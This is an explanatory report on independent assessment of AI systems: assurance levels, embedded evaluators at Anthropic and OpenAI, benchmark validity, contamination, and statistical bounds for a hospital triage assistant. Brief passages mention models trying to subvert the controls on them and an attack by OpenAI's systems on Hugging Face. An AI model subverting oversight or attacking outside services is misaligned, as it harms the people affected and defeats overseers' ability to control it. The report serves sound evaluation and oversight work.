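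Staff can tell an assessor what to look for in all this material. An engineer might mention that the team stopped testing a certain kind of case because the results were embarrassing, which no document would record. Observing the assistant in use shows how nurses react to it, though people tend to follow procedures more carefully when an assessor is watching. Live observation also covers too few patients to measure rare errors well.

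### AI Assurance Levels

Two audit reports can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. The levels grade how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can justify, based mainly on how much the auditor had to take on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the highest level of practice at the time and recommend it as a baseline for all companies with models near the state of the art. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

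An auditor at AAL-3 would take still less on trust, and one at AAL-4 could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet. A company could try to deceive an auditor by showing it a different model, editing logs or keeping a project off the books, and ruling this out would require ways to verify what runs on the company's computers. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research on such methods.

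A hospital could use the idea behind the levels, although they were not designed for hospital software. If an assessor accepted the company's word that its test cases came from real patients, the assessor should disclose that in the report so the hospital can decide whether to ask for the records. A higher level isn't always worth the money. A company selling a scheduling tool, for example, has little reason to deceive anyone, and the tool's errors do little harm.

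### METR inside Anthropic

In late 2026 two AI companies began to let outside assessors work on their premises. One of them, Anthropic, announced in October that it had started to give METR staff "employee-like access". It gave six of them company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can redact some information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

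METR's first large study under this arrangement examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

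Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate from public information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which put the speed-up just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. The public version said only that the speed-up was "not yet" that high.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR had the right to disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

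Even when redactions are disclosed, readers can't see the missing evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have reached a different figure from the same material. Investors also trust financial auditors who have seen records the public can't, but those auditors work to common standards, and in the United States a public oversight board inspects their work and can punish them. AI auditors have no similar body, so readers of METR's study have to rely on METR's reputation. Brundage and colleagues want one to be created.

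### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has its own subject and terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
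| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |

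Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought and many transcripts from training and testing. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This vetting is reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but a company could also use it to keep out a critic. Transluce can take disputes over its conditions to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

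Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally. Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions affected its conclusions and which access requests OpenAI declined. The board's safety committee will receive the full report.

A different restriction applies to Apollo, whose terms are quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI against an employee's misunderstanding or rumour, but it also gives the company some control over some of the most revealing evidence, since employees may describe problems that nobody wrote down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal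 and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics say this falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he also used the phrase "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

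The critics are right about access. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilots can still support narrow claims, and Transluce may be able to establish whether OpenAI's tests detect deception in the released models it examines. But people may mistake four narrow assessments for a general approval of OpenAI's safety.

Goodfire's role also shows why the White House accord needs a definition of independence. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord, but he thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Work that mainly helps the developer improve its product can be valuable, but if OpenAI directs that work, it would be close to first-party assessment under the ISO/IEC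 vocabulary.

METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, because it drew on interviews and internal records from across the company. The OpenAI pilots go into some of the same depth but are narrower. Neither arrangement comes near AAL-4, because both companies still decide much of what the assessors see.

### Confidentiality and access

Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some safety information secret. Malicious people could use some of it, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Anthropic said the redactions in METR's study removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. The misuse argument is strong for information such as how to defeat a safeguard. The commercial argument is harder to assess from outside, because the same redaction can both slow a dangerous race between developers and protect a company's lead.

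Assessors want deep access because tests of a finished model miss much of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe dangers arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development and that tests of the final version couldn't have caught it. The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is therefore a serious limitation, although the board committee will see them.

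How much an assessor can see is a separate question from how much gets published. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. The full report would go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. Assessors also have to show that they can keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing.

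Failing to agree in advance who gets the full report can lead to a dispute, as it did in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR study, and Anthropic declined. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Byrne's request is reasonable, because the risk that rivals will read a published report doesn't justify keeping it from everyone else, though Anthropic could fairly ask how the committee would keep it secure.

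The hospital can avoid this dispute by settling the terms before the assessment. The triage company has less to keep secret, perhaps the wording of its instructions to the model and the design of its search step. The contract could let the company remove those from the public report while giving the hospital the full version in confidence. It should also require the assessor to list everything it asked for and didn't get, and bar the company from removing results or the number of cases they are based on. A miss rate of 1.5 percent could mean 6 missed emergencies in 400 or 3 in 200, and the hospital needs to know which to judge how much to trust the figure.

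## Designing tests that represent the sector's work

Even a complete and honest count of missed emergencies can mislead the hospital if the test cases don't resemble its patients. Four hundred textbook heart attack cases, written in neat sentences by a doctor, would reveal little about how the assistant handles a frightened man who types "feel weird, arm hurts". So before relying on a score, an assessor has to check how the company designed the test to assess its claim.

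### From "safe triage" to a number

Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels, adapting the same political science scheme as Chouldechova and colleagues. For the phrase "safe triage", the levels might look like this:

| Level | What it contains | For "safe triage" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | A nurse thinks of patients who get worse in the waiting room, a manager thinks of crowding, and a patient wonders whether anyone will believe her |
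| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things someone can observe | Every true emergency gets the top rating. For each patient, the rating is right, too low, too high or missing |
| Instrument | The tools and procedures that produce the measurements | A panel of physicians, its written instructions, a script that reads the assistant's ratings, and a formula |
| Measurements | The results | 6 missed emergencies in 400 |

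Systematising the background concept means leaving things out. The definition in the table covers wrong ratings but not patients who give up and go home because the assistant put them at the back of the queue. A patients' group could object to that without knowing about software, which is one reason Wallach and colleagues want the definition settled before anyone builds the instrument. The definition must also specify how the observations combine, here into the miss rate that the company and the hospitals agreed.

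The instrument can then differ from the definition without anyone noticing. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a bug that omits one count from the total. The triage company's script might likewise skip blank ratings, although the written definition counts them as misses.

Separating the levels shows what a disagreement is about. In the triage experiments by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the results depended on whether "see a doctor today" counted as a miss, which is a question about the definition, and on whether the model had to answer with a single letter, which is a question about the instrument. Running more cases would not have settled either question.

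AI researchers often don't define the concept they are testing for. Wallach and colleagues point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for stereotyping. Both define a stereotype only loosely, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

### Content, criterion and construct validity

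A test that is valid for one claim can be useless for another. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) therefore start with the claim and ask which kinds of validity it needs. Content, criterion and construct validity matter most when designing a test.

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the relevant cases. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give an example from mathematics in *Measuring what Matters*. The questions in AIME, a school competition, use convenient numbers because the contestants have no calculators. A benchmark made from those questions would leave out the larger numbers on which language models struggle. A triage test in which every patient had exactly one illness would have the same fault.

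Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with, or predicts, an outcome or standard that people already trust. AI companies cite scores on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a high GPQA score doesn't establish that a model will diagnose patients well, because diagnosis may draw on different abilities and the evidence published with GPQA doesn't show that scores predict later performance. If the triage company cited its model's GPQA score, it would need evidence that models with higher scores miss fewer emergencies.

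Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the abstract quality it is supposed to measure, and nothing else. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of construct validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank the models in a similar order, and their rankings should agree more than those of benchmarks that measure different qualities.

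One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. The analysis didn't remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on most benchmarks and may explain part of this similarity. Even so, high BBQ accuracy is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, and BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

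A flawed test can still support a modest claim. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, a generally valid measure of school maths but a more doubtful measure of logical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues would also adjust the standard of evidence to the possible harm. They would accept fairly light evidence for a claim about solving puzzles but require strict conditions and independent replication for one about medical triage.

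### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

To find out how common such faults are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that were clearly off-topic, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

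| What the experts looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Test items taken only from data that was easy to get | 12.3% |
| Test items taken partly from such data | A further 27.0% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Some evidence or argument that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

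Almost every paper had a weakness. About half of the definitions that were given were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". The low figure for statistics is probably the most serious problem for a buyer, because without an estimate of uncertainty, nobody can tell whether one model was better than another or just lucky.

The percentages are approximate, because when second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, their agreement with the first reviewers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review shows that publication at a respected conference is a poor guarantee of validity. It can't show how good the tests of medical products are, because it left out medical journals and most benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

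### Where the cases come from

Published cases are the easiest way to test the triage assistant, but they are tidier than real ones, and the model may have been trained on them. A language model could write thousands more, but these would reflect its training rather than actual patients. Old hospital records describe real people and what happened to them, but usually in a nurse's words rather than the patient's.

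New patients are probably the best main source of test cases. The company could ask adults arriving at several hospitals to type their symptoms, hide the assistant's rating, and let the nurses triage everyone as usual. This takes longer and requires the patients' consent, but it provides the kind of wording the assistant will receive in use. Including every willing patient who arrives in a set period also stops the company from choosing easy cases.

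This method finds few emergencies. If 5 percent of arrivals are true emergencies, the company needs about 8,000 patients to find 400. It may therefore want to add emergencies from other sources, but they would then make up a larger share of the test set than of arrivals, which can affect the results.

Suppose 90 percent of emergencies are typical, such as crushing chest pain, and the assistant misses 1 percent of them. The other 10 percent are unusual, such as a heart attack without chest pain, and it misses 15 percent of those. The true miss rate is 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 15, or 2.4 percent, which is over the 2 percent limit. But if only 2 percent of the emergencies in the test are unusual, the expected result is about 1.3 percent, and the assistant appears to pass comfortably. If half are unusual, the expected result is 8 percent.

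Each of these tests has some use, but the one with many unusual cases gives the best information about the assistant's weakness, as long as the company reports the two groups separately and weights them by their real shares, which brings the figure back to 2.4 percent. An assessor should ask for the weighted rate and the rate for each group, and find out where the figures for the real shares came from.

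The company still needs physicians to write cases for the rarest conditions. These cases belong in a separate list outside the miss rate, because nobody knows how often such patients arrive. Questions designed to trip the assistant up belong outside the miss rate too, because they help find faults but can't establish how often those faults will occur in ordinary use. Bean and colleagues also recommend including several versions of the same case, because small changes in wording can change a language model's answer. For example, the company could add spelling mistakes or put the most alarming symptom last.

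### Contamination

A test is contaminated if the model encountered its questions, or close copies of them, in training. The model may then remember an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers who wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K found that models did markedly worse on them. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination. Contamination can happen unintentionally, since training data comes from much of the public internet.

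Using new, unpublished patient cases mostly avoids the problem of testing the assistant on cases it saw in training. If the company has to use published cases, it can compare the assistant's results on them with its results on new cases of similar difficulty. Much better results on the published cases would suggest that the assistant had memorized them. Test authors can also put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data, but this only works if developers search for the string.

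Contamination can also happen gradually. Suppose the triage company runs its 400 emergencies, rewrites the assistant's instructions to fix the failures, and repeats this 20 times. The model has never trained on the cases, but the company has fitted the product to them, so the final score will be too high. The company should use one set of cases for development, and the assessor should hold a separate set for the assessment and find out how many times anyone has run it.

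### Who sets the right answer

The panel decides which patients were true emergencies, so an assessor should find out how far its members agree. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Kappa is useful in triage because most patients aren't emergencies, so raters can agree on most of them by chance. Suppose two physicians review the same 1,000 patients and each identify 50 emergencies, but only 25 patients are on both lists. Each physician has rejected half of the other's emergencies, yet they agree on 95 percent of the patients. If each had picked 50 patients at random, they would still agree on about 90.5 percent, so kappa is only (0.95 − 0.905)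 / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

Clearer written instructions can reduce this disagreement, and a trial run on a few dozen cases will show where the instructions are vague. Panel members should label the cases independently, before any discussion and without seeing the assistant's answers. Some disagreement will remain, so the company should keep each doctor's vote as well as the majority verdict. The hospital may worry less about six missed emergencies if the panel was split on five of them than if it was unanimous on all six.

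The company might instead use the patient's final diagnosis. This would judge the assistant with hindsight, although it seems more objective. A patient may type symptoms that no doctor would find alarming, then have a heart attack that evening. The panel's view is therefore the fairer test of the assistant, but the final diagnosis shows how far anyone can triage safely from typed symptoms alone. The hospital would benefit from seeing both, but the parties have to agree in advance which one to use for the pass mark.

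### Scoring by people or by another model

If the assistant must choose from a fixed list of ratings, a simple script can score it. If it answers in prose, a person or a language model has to read each answer and decide what it advised. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 percent of benchmarks used a language model as a judge for at least some of the scoring and 13 percent used human ratings. A model is much cheaper than human raters and isn't affected by fatigue, but it may share the weaknesses of the system it is judging.

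An assessor can find out by having people score a sample too. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, wanted a model to sort benchmark questions by subject, so they had experts label 597 of them and compared three models with the experts. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.75 on one set of categories and 0.82 on another. The triage company could do the same with the assistant's answers and include plenty of missed emergencies in the sample, because grading mistakes matter most on those. An assessor who knows the grader's error rates can also correct the final figure for them.

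Using a language model to score a benchmark can affect how the benchmark ranks AI systems. When Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks scored this way with all the others, sharing that scoring method predicted similar rankings, but measuring the same concept did not. When they divided the formats more finely, both predicted similar rankings, though format was still the stronger predictor. A buyer comparing two products should therefore check that both were scored by the same method.

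### Legal research tools

These choices matter to lawyers because courts have punished some of them for citing cases that a chatbot invented. By 2024, the main legal research companies were selling AI tools that they said had solved this problem. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Both companies' tools retrieved material from their own legal databases.

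Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, including some from preparation for the bar exam
- 70 on law that differs between courts or had recently changed
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 that contained a false assumption, to see whether the tool would correct it

The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't later drop any the tools answered well. They then put each question to three products and to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no database to search.

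People with legal training scored every answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then for whether the sources it cited supported it. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete. To check the scoring, another person relabelled 48 answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the original label 85.4 percent of the time (kappa = 0.77).

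| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | More than 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval seems to have helped. The table also shows why an assessor should account for unanswered questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. If incomplete answers are excluded, nearly half of its answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

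The companies' claims also depended on what they meant by "hallucination". LexisNexis's promise was true in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the opinions of the fictional judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision as support for the opposite of what the court had held. These errors may be more dangerous than an invented case, because a lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss them.

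Some of the questions were deliberately difficult, and a different mix would have produced different rates, so these rates don't show how often the tools hallucinate in a lawyer's ordinary work. But the tools also hallucinated often on general legal research, so the difficult questions can't explain the result. The test also dates from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards, so the figures aren't a reliable guide to products on sale now.

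Thomson Reuters refused the researchers' first three requests to use Westlaw's AI tool, and agreed only after they had published results for its other product. A law firm considering such a tool could use the same study design with questions from its own practice, and would have more power than a university to insist on access.

### Turning the AI Act into benchmarks

Magesh and colleagues could build their test around one clear promise, whereas the EU AI Act contains dozens of broad requirements. Several groups have tried to find out how many of these a benchmark can cover.

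In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) worked out what each of the Act's six ethical principles might require of a language model and looked for existing benchmarks to match. According to INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute that helped develop the framework, the suite has 27 benchmarks. One robustness test, for example, measures how much a model's score changes when general knowledge questions are paraphrased or contain spelling errors. Guldimann and colleagues ran the suite on 12 models and found that the smaller ones were generally weak on robustness and safety, and that almost all the models did poorly on diversity and fairness.

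Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate way to measure whether a model's output can be explained, or how easily people can correct or reverse its effects. For interpretability, they substituted a measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is useful but doesn't measure interpretability itself. They drew no technical requirements from the principle of human oversight, because it concerns how people use a system and the suite tests only the model.

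Even where a test exists, it may not show whether a provider meets its duty. The Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The suite checks this with 74 questions that test whether the model will deny being human. The triage company could meet the duty with a clear notice on the screen, whatever the model says. A model that passes all 74 could still leave patients unaware if they don't think to ask.

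Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not an official tool and that its results have no legal force. The European Commission welcomed it as "a first step" in a comment published by LatticeFlow AI, which co-developed the tool. The developers have since released a second version with harder benchmarks, partly because of contamination and because the best models were scoring too close to the maximum on the old ones. According to COMPL-AI's project page, scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, even on benchmarks with the same name.

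Prandi and colleagues started with popular benchmarks and checked how much of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models the benchmarks covered. The code lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm. They used a model they had checked against experts to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into these categories.

More than half of the questions related to a model's tendency to make things up, though most of these were ordinary exam questions on which any wrong answer counted as making something up. Only 31 concerned the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and only 17 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

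These are real gaps in the six benchmarks, but Prandi and colleagues' own survey of five developers shows that OpenAI and Anthropic also used SecureBio, a biology test outside the six. The low counts are also less certain than they look. A sample of 597 questions would probably include none of the 17 on weapons, so the check against experts barely tests how well the model recognised that category. The study is good evidence that a company can't meet the code by quoting scores from well-known benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about what the largest companies test in private.

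The triage company could use the same method on its own test by counting the test cases for each hazard in the risk file that the AI Act requires. Suppose the file lists sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a condition the assistant might miss. If the test contains only two sepsis cases, the overall miss rate gives almost no information about how often the assistant misses sepsis. This exercise takes an afternoon and would probably improve most tests.

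### Lessons from cars, aircraft and medicines

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons from other industries that have had decades to learn how to test dangerous products: tests should measure what matters in real use, the measures should be continually refined, and institutions should be built to carry out the testing.

Drug companies test a new medicine in several stages before giving it to many patients, and aircraft makers run simulations before anyone flies. Monitoring continues after release. For example, a US reporting system helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, and health authorities adjusted the dosage for males aged 12 to 17, who faced the greatest risk.

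This lesson suits the triage assistant well, because it has one job and the hospital can describe what failure looks like. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because the supplier can't list everything people will do with it. Simulation is also harder than in aviation, where engineers can simulate a wing because they understand how air flows around it. Nobody has a theory that predicts how a language model will respond to an unfamiliar description of pain, so simulated patients can reveal faults but can't replace real patients. Reporting errors also takes extra effort, because a patient the assistant wrongly rates as non-urgent may end up at a different hospital, where nobody knows software was involved.

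The second lesson, which comes mainly from cars, is that safety work can widen in scope over time. Early campaigns focused on bad drivers. Later, regulators began to ask how well a car protects the people inside it, and European rules eventually added pedestrians and cyclists. A triage test could likewise start with missed emergencies and later add patients who leave before anyone sees them.

Each change to a test makes it harder to compare new results with old ones, as the two versions of COMPL-AI show. AI developers face this problem more often than car makers because their tests become outdated faster, sometimes within months, as models improve or the questions leak. When a company replaces a test, it should run the old and new ones on the same version of the product at least once. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a different score reflects a change in the product or only the change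 of test.

The third lesson is that good testing needs money and authority. A 1966 law led to the US agency that sets and enforces safety standards for cars, and by the early 1980s its monitoring had resulted in the recall of millions of defective vehicles and tyres. AI has no testing body with comparable powers, and testing costs are rising. Weidinger and colleagues note that in 2022, running one large set of benchmarks once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. For a triage test, the physicians' time might well cost more than the computing.

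This seems to be the most important lesson for AI. A shared institution could collect real triage cases from many hospitals, pay a panel to label them, keep them secret and replace some every year. Small companies could then afford a good test, contamination would be less of a problem, and hospitals could compare products on the same patients.

However, any gap in a shared test would affect every product at once. BBQ supplied 96 percent of the bias questions in Prandi and colleagues' collection, but Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score was closer to a measure of reasoning than of bias. An institution that keeps its triage cases secret should therefore publish its definition of an emergency, its rules for choosing patients and the level of agreement among its physicians, so that outsiders can look for what it has missed.

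## Calculating how much reliability the results support

Even when a test uses the right patients and accurate labels, its result comes from a limited number of patients and is therefore consistent with a range of true miss rates. Suppose the triage company runs a first trial on 2,000 arriving adults. The panel of physicians identifies 80 true emergencies, and the assistant misses none of them. The company has claimed, with 95 percent confidence, that the assistant misses at most 2 percent of emergencies. Even with no misses, 80 emergencies are far too few to support that claim.

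### A perfect score on 80 emergencies

An assistant with a true miss rate of 2 percent has a 0.98 chance of rating any one emergency correctly. Its chance of rating 80 in a row correctly is 0.98 to the 80th power, or about 0.20. So an assistant at the limit would get a perfect score in about one trial in five. An assistant that misses 3 percent, as the hospitals' nurses do, would still get a perfect score about 9 percent of the time.

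To find the highest miss rate still compatible with the result, the assessor looks for the rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5 percent chance. If the miss rate is p and the test includes n emergencies, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper confidence bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 80 emergencies, the bound is 3.7 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of emergencies is an easy approximation and gives 3.75 percent. The trial was therefore too small to establish the 2 percent claim. It also isn't evidence against the assistant, whose true rate may be well below 2 percent.

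The 95 percent describes the method, in that an assessor who always calculates the bound this way will set it below the true rate at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular assistant misses fewer than 3.7 percent of emergencies can differ from 95 percent, because it also depends on what people knew about the assistant before the trial.

The other 1,920 patients provide no evidence for this claim, because the claim's limit is a share of true emergencies. Dividing 3 by all 2,000 patients would give a bound of 0.15 percent, about 25 times too low.

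### Allowing for a few misses

The same equation gives the number of emergencies the trial should have included. At a 2 percent miss rate, the chance of a perfect score first falls below 5 percent at 149 emergencies. If the assistant misses some, the assessor adds up the chances of each number of misses from zero to the number observed, and again looks for the point where the total falls below 5 percent.

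| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed | Arriving patients needed, if 4 percent are emergencies | Chance that an assistant with a true miss rate of 1 percent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 3,725 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 5,900 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 7,825 | 39% |
| 3 | 386 | 9,650 | 46% |

The last column matters most to the company. An assistant that misses 1 percent of emergencies, half the rate the claim allows, would still fail the smallest of these tests nearly four times out of five. To give it a four-in-five chance of passing, the company would need a test with about 900 emergencies, or more than 22,000 patients. Small tests protect patients from bad products as well as large tests do, but they also fail many good products.

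With 400 emergencies, the assistant could miss at most three. The upper bound for six misses in 400 is about 2.9 percent.

The parties have to choose a row before the test begins. Suppose the company plans for 149 emergencies, sees one miss, and decides to continue to 236. An assistant with a true miss rate of 2 percent now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from about 5 percent to 7.5 percent. Some statistical designs allow interim looks at the data, but they set stricter limits at each look. An assessor should be suspicious of a sample size that nobody wrote down in advance.

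### Patients at the same hospital

The formula treats the 80 emergencies as independent, but they provide less evidence than 80 independent cases would if patients at the same hospital tend to get similar results. This might happen because a hospital's screen cuts off long messages, or because its patients describe pain in a way the model handles badly. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. At 0, results from the same hospital are no more alike than results from different hospitals, and at 1, every patient at a hospital gets the same result.

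To correct for the resemblance, the assessor divides the number of emergencies by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (emergencies per hospital − 1) × correlation

If the trial had 20 emergencies at each of four hospitals and the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The 80 emergencies then count as about 41 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3.7 to about 7 percent. The calculation is approximate and relies on an assumed correlation. A trial with no misses cannot show whether misses cluster, so the assessor has to take the correlation from earlier studies and say so.

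Adding patients at the same four hospitals soon stops helping. However many the company recruits there, they count as at most 80 independent emergencies (4 / 0.05), so even a perfect score could not bring the bound below 3.7 percent. With 20 emergencies at each of 15 hospitals, 300 in all, a perfect score would be enough. With eight hospitals, the company would need about 257 at each, or more than 2,000 in all.

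This correction applies if the four hospitals stand in for others that may buy the assistant. If they are the only hospitals that will ever use it, the assessor doesn't need to estimate performance elsewhere and can treat the emergencies as 80 separate cases, provided each hospital's share of the test matches its share of patients. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI benchmarks. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which the trade publication ExecutiveGov explains is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

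NIST observes that evaluators often average question scores without saying which kind of accuracy they mean, although each kind needs its own method of calculating uncertainty. In the triage trial, giving the assistant the same 80 cases 100 times would measure its performance on those patients very precisely. But the hospitals are buying the assistant for future patients, and they would learn almost nothing more about its performance on them.

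Keller and colleagues compare simple averages with generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions rather than from chance differences between runs. An assessor could fit one with hospitals and patients as separate sources of variation, which would show whether the company should spend its money on more hospitals or more patients. With few or no misses, though, the model depends heavily on its assumptions. NIST has also drafted broader voluntary guidance, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. Both documents are about benchmarks, so an assessor would have to adapt them to a trial with patients.

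### Small groups of patients

Suppose 12 of the 80 emergencies were in patients over 90, and the assistant missed none of those. The bound for 12 cases is 22 percent, so the company can truthfully report a perfect record with these patients even though the assistant could be missing one in five of their emergencies.

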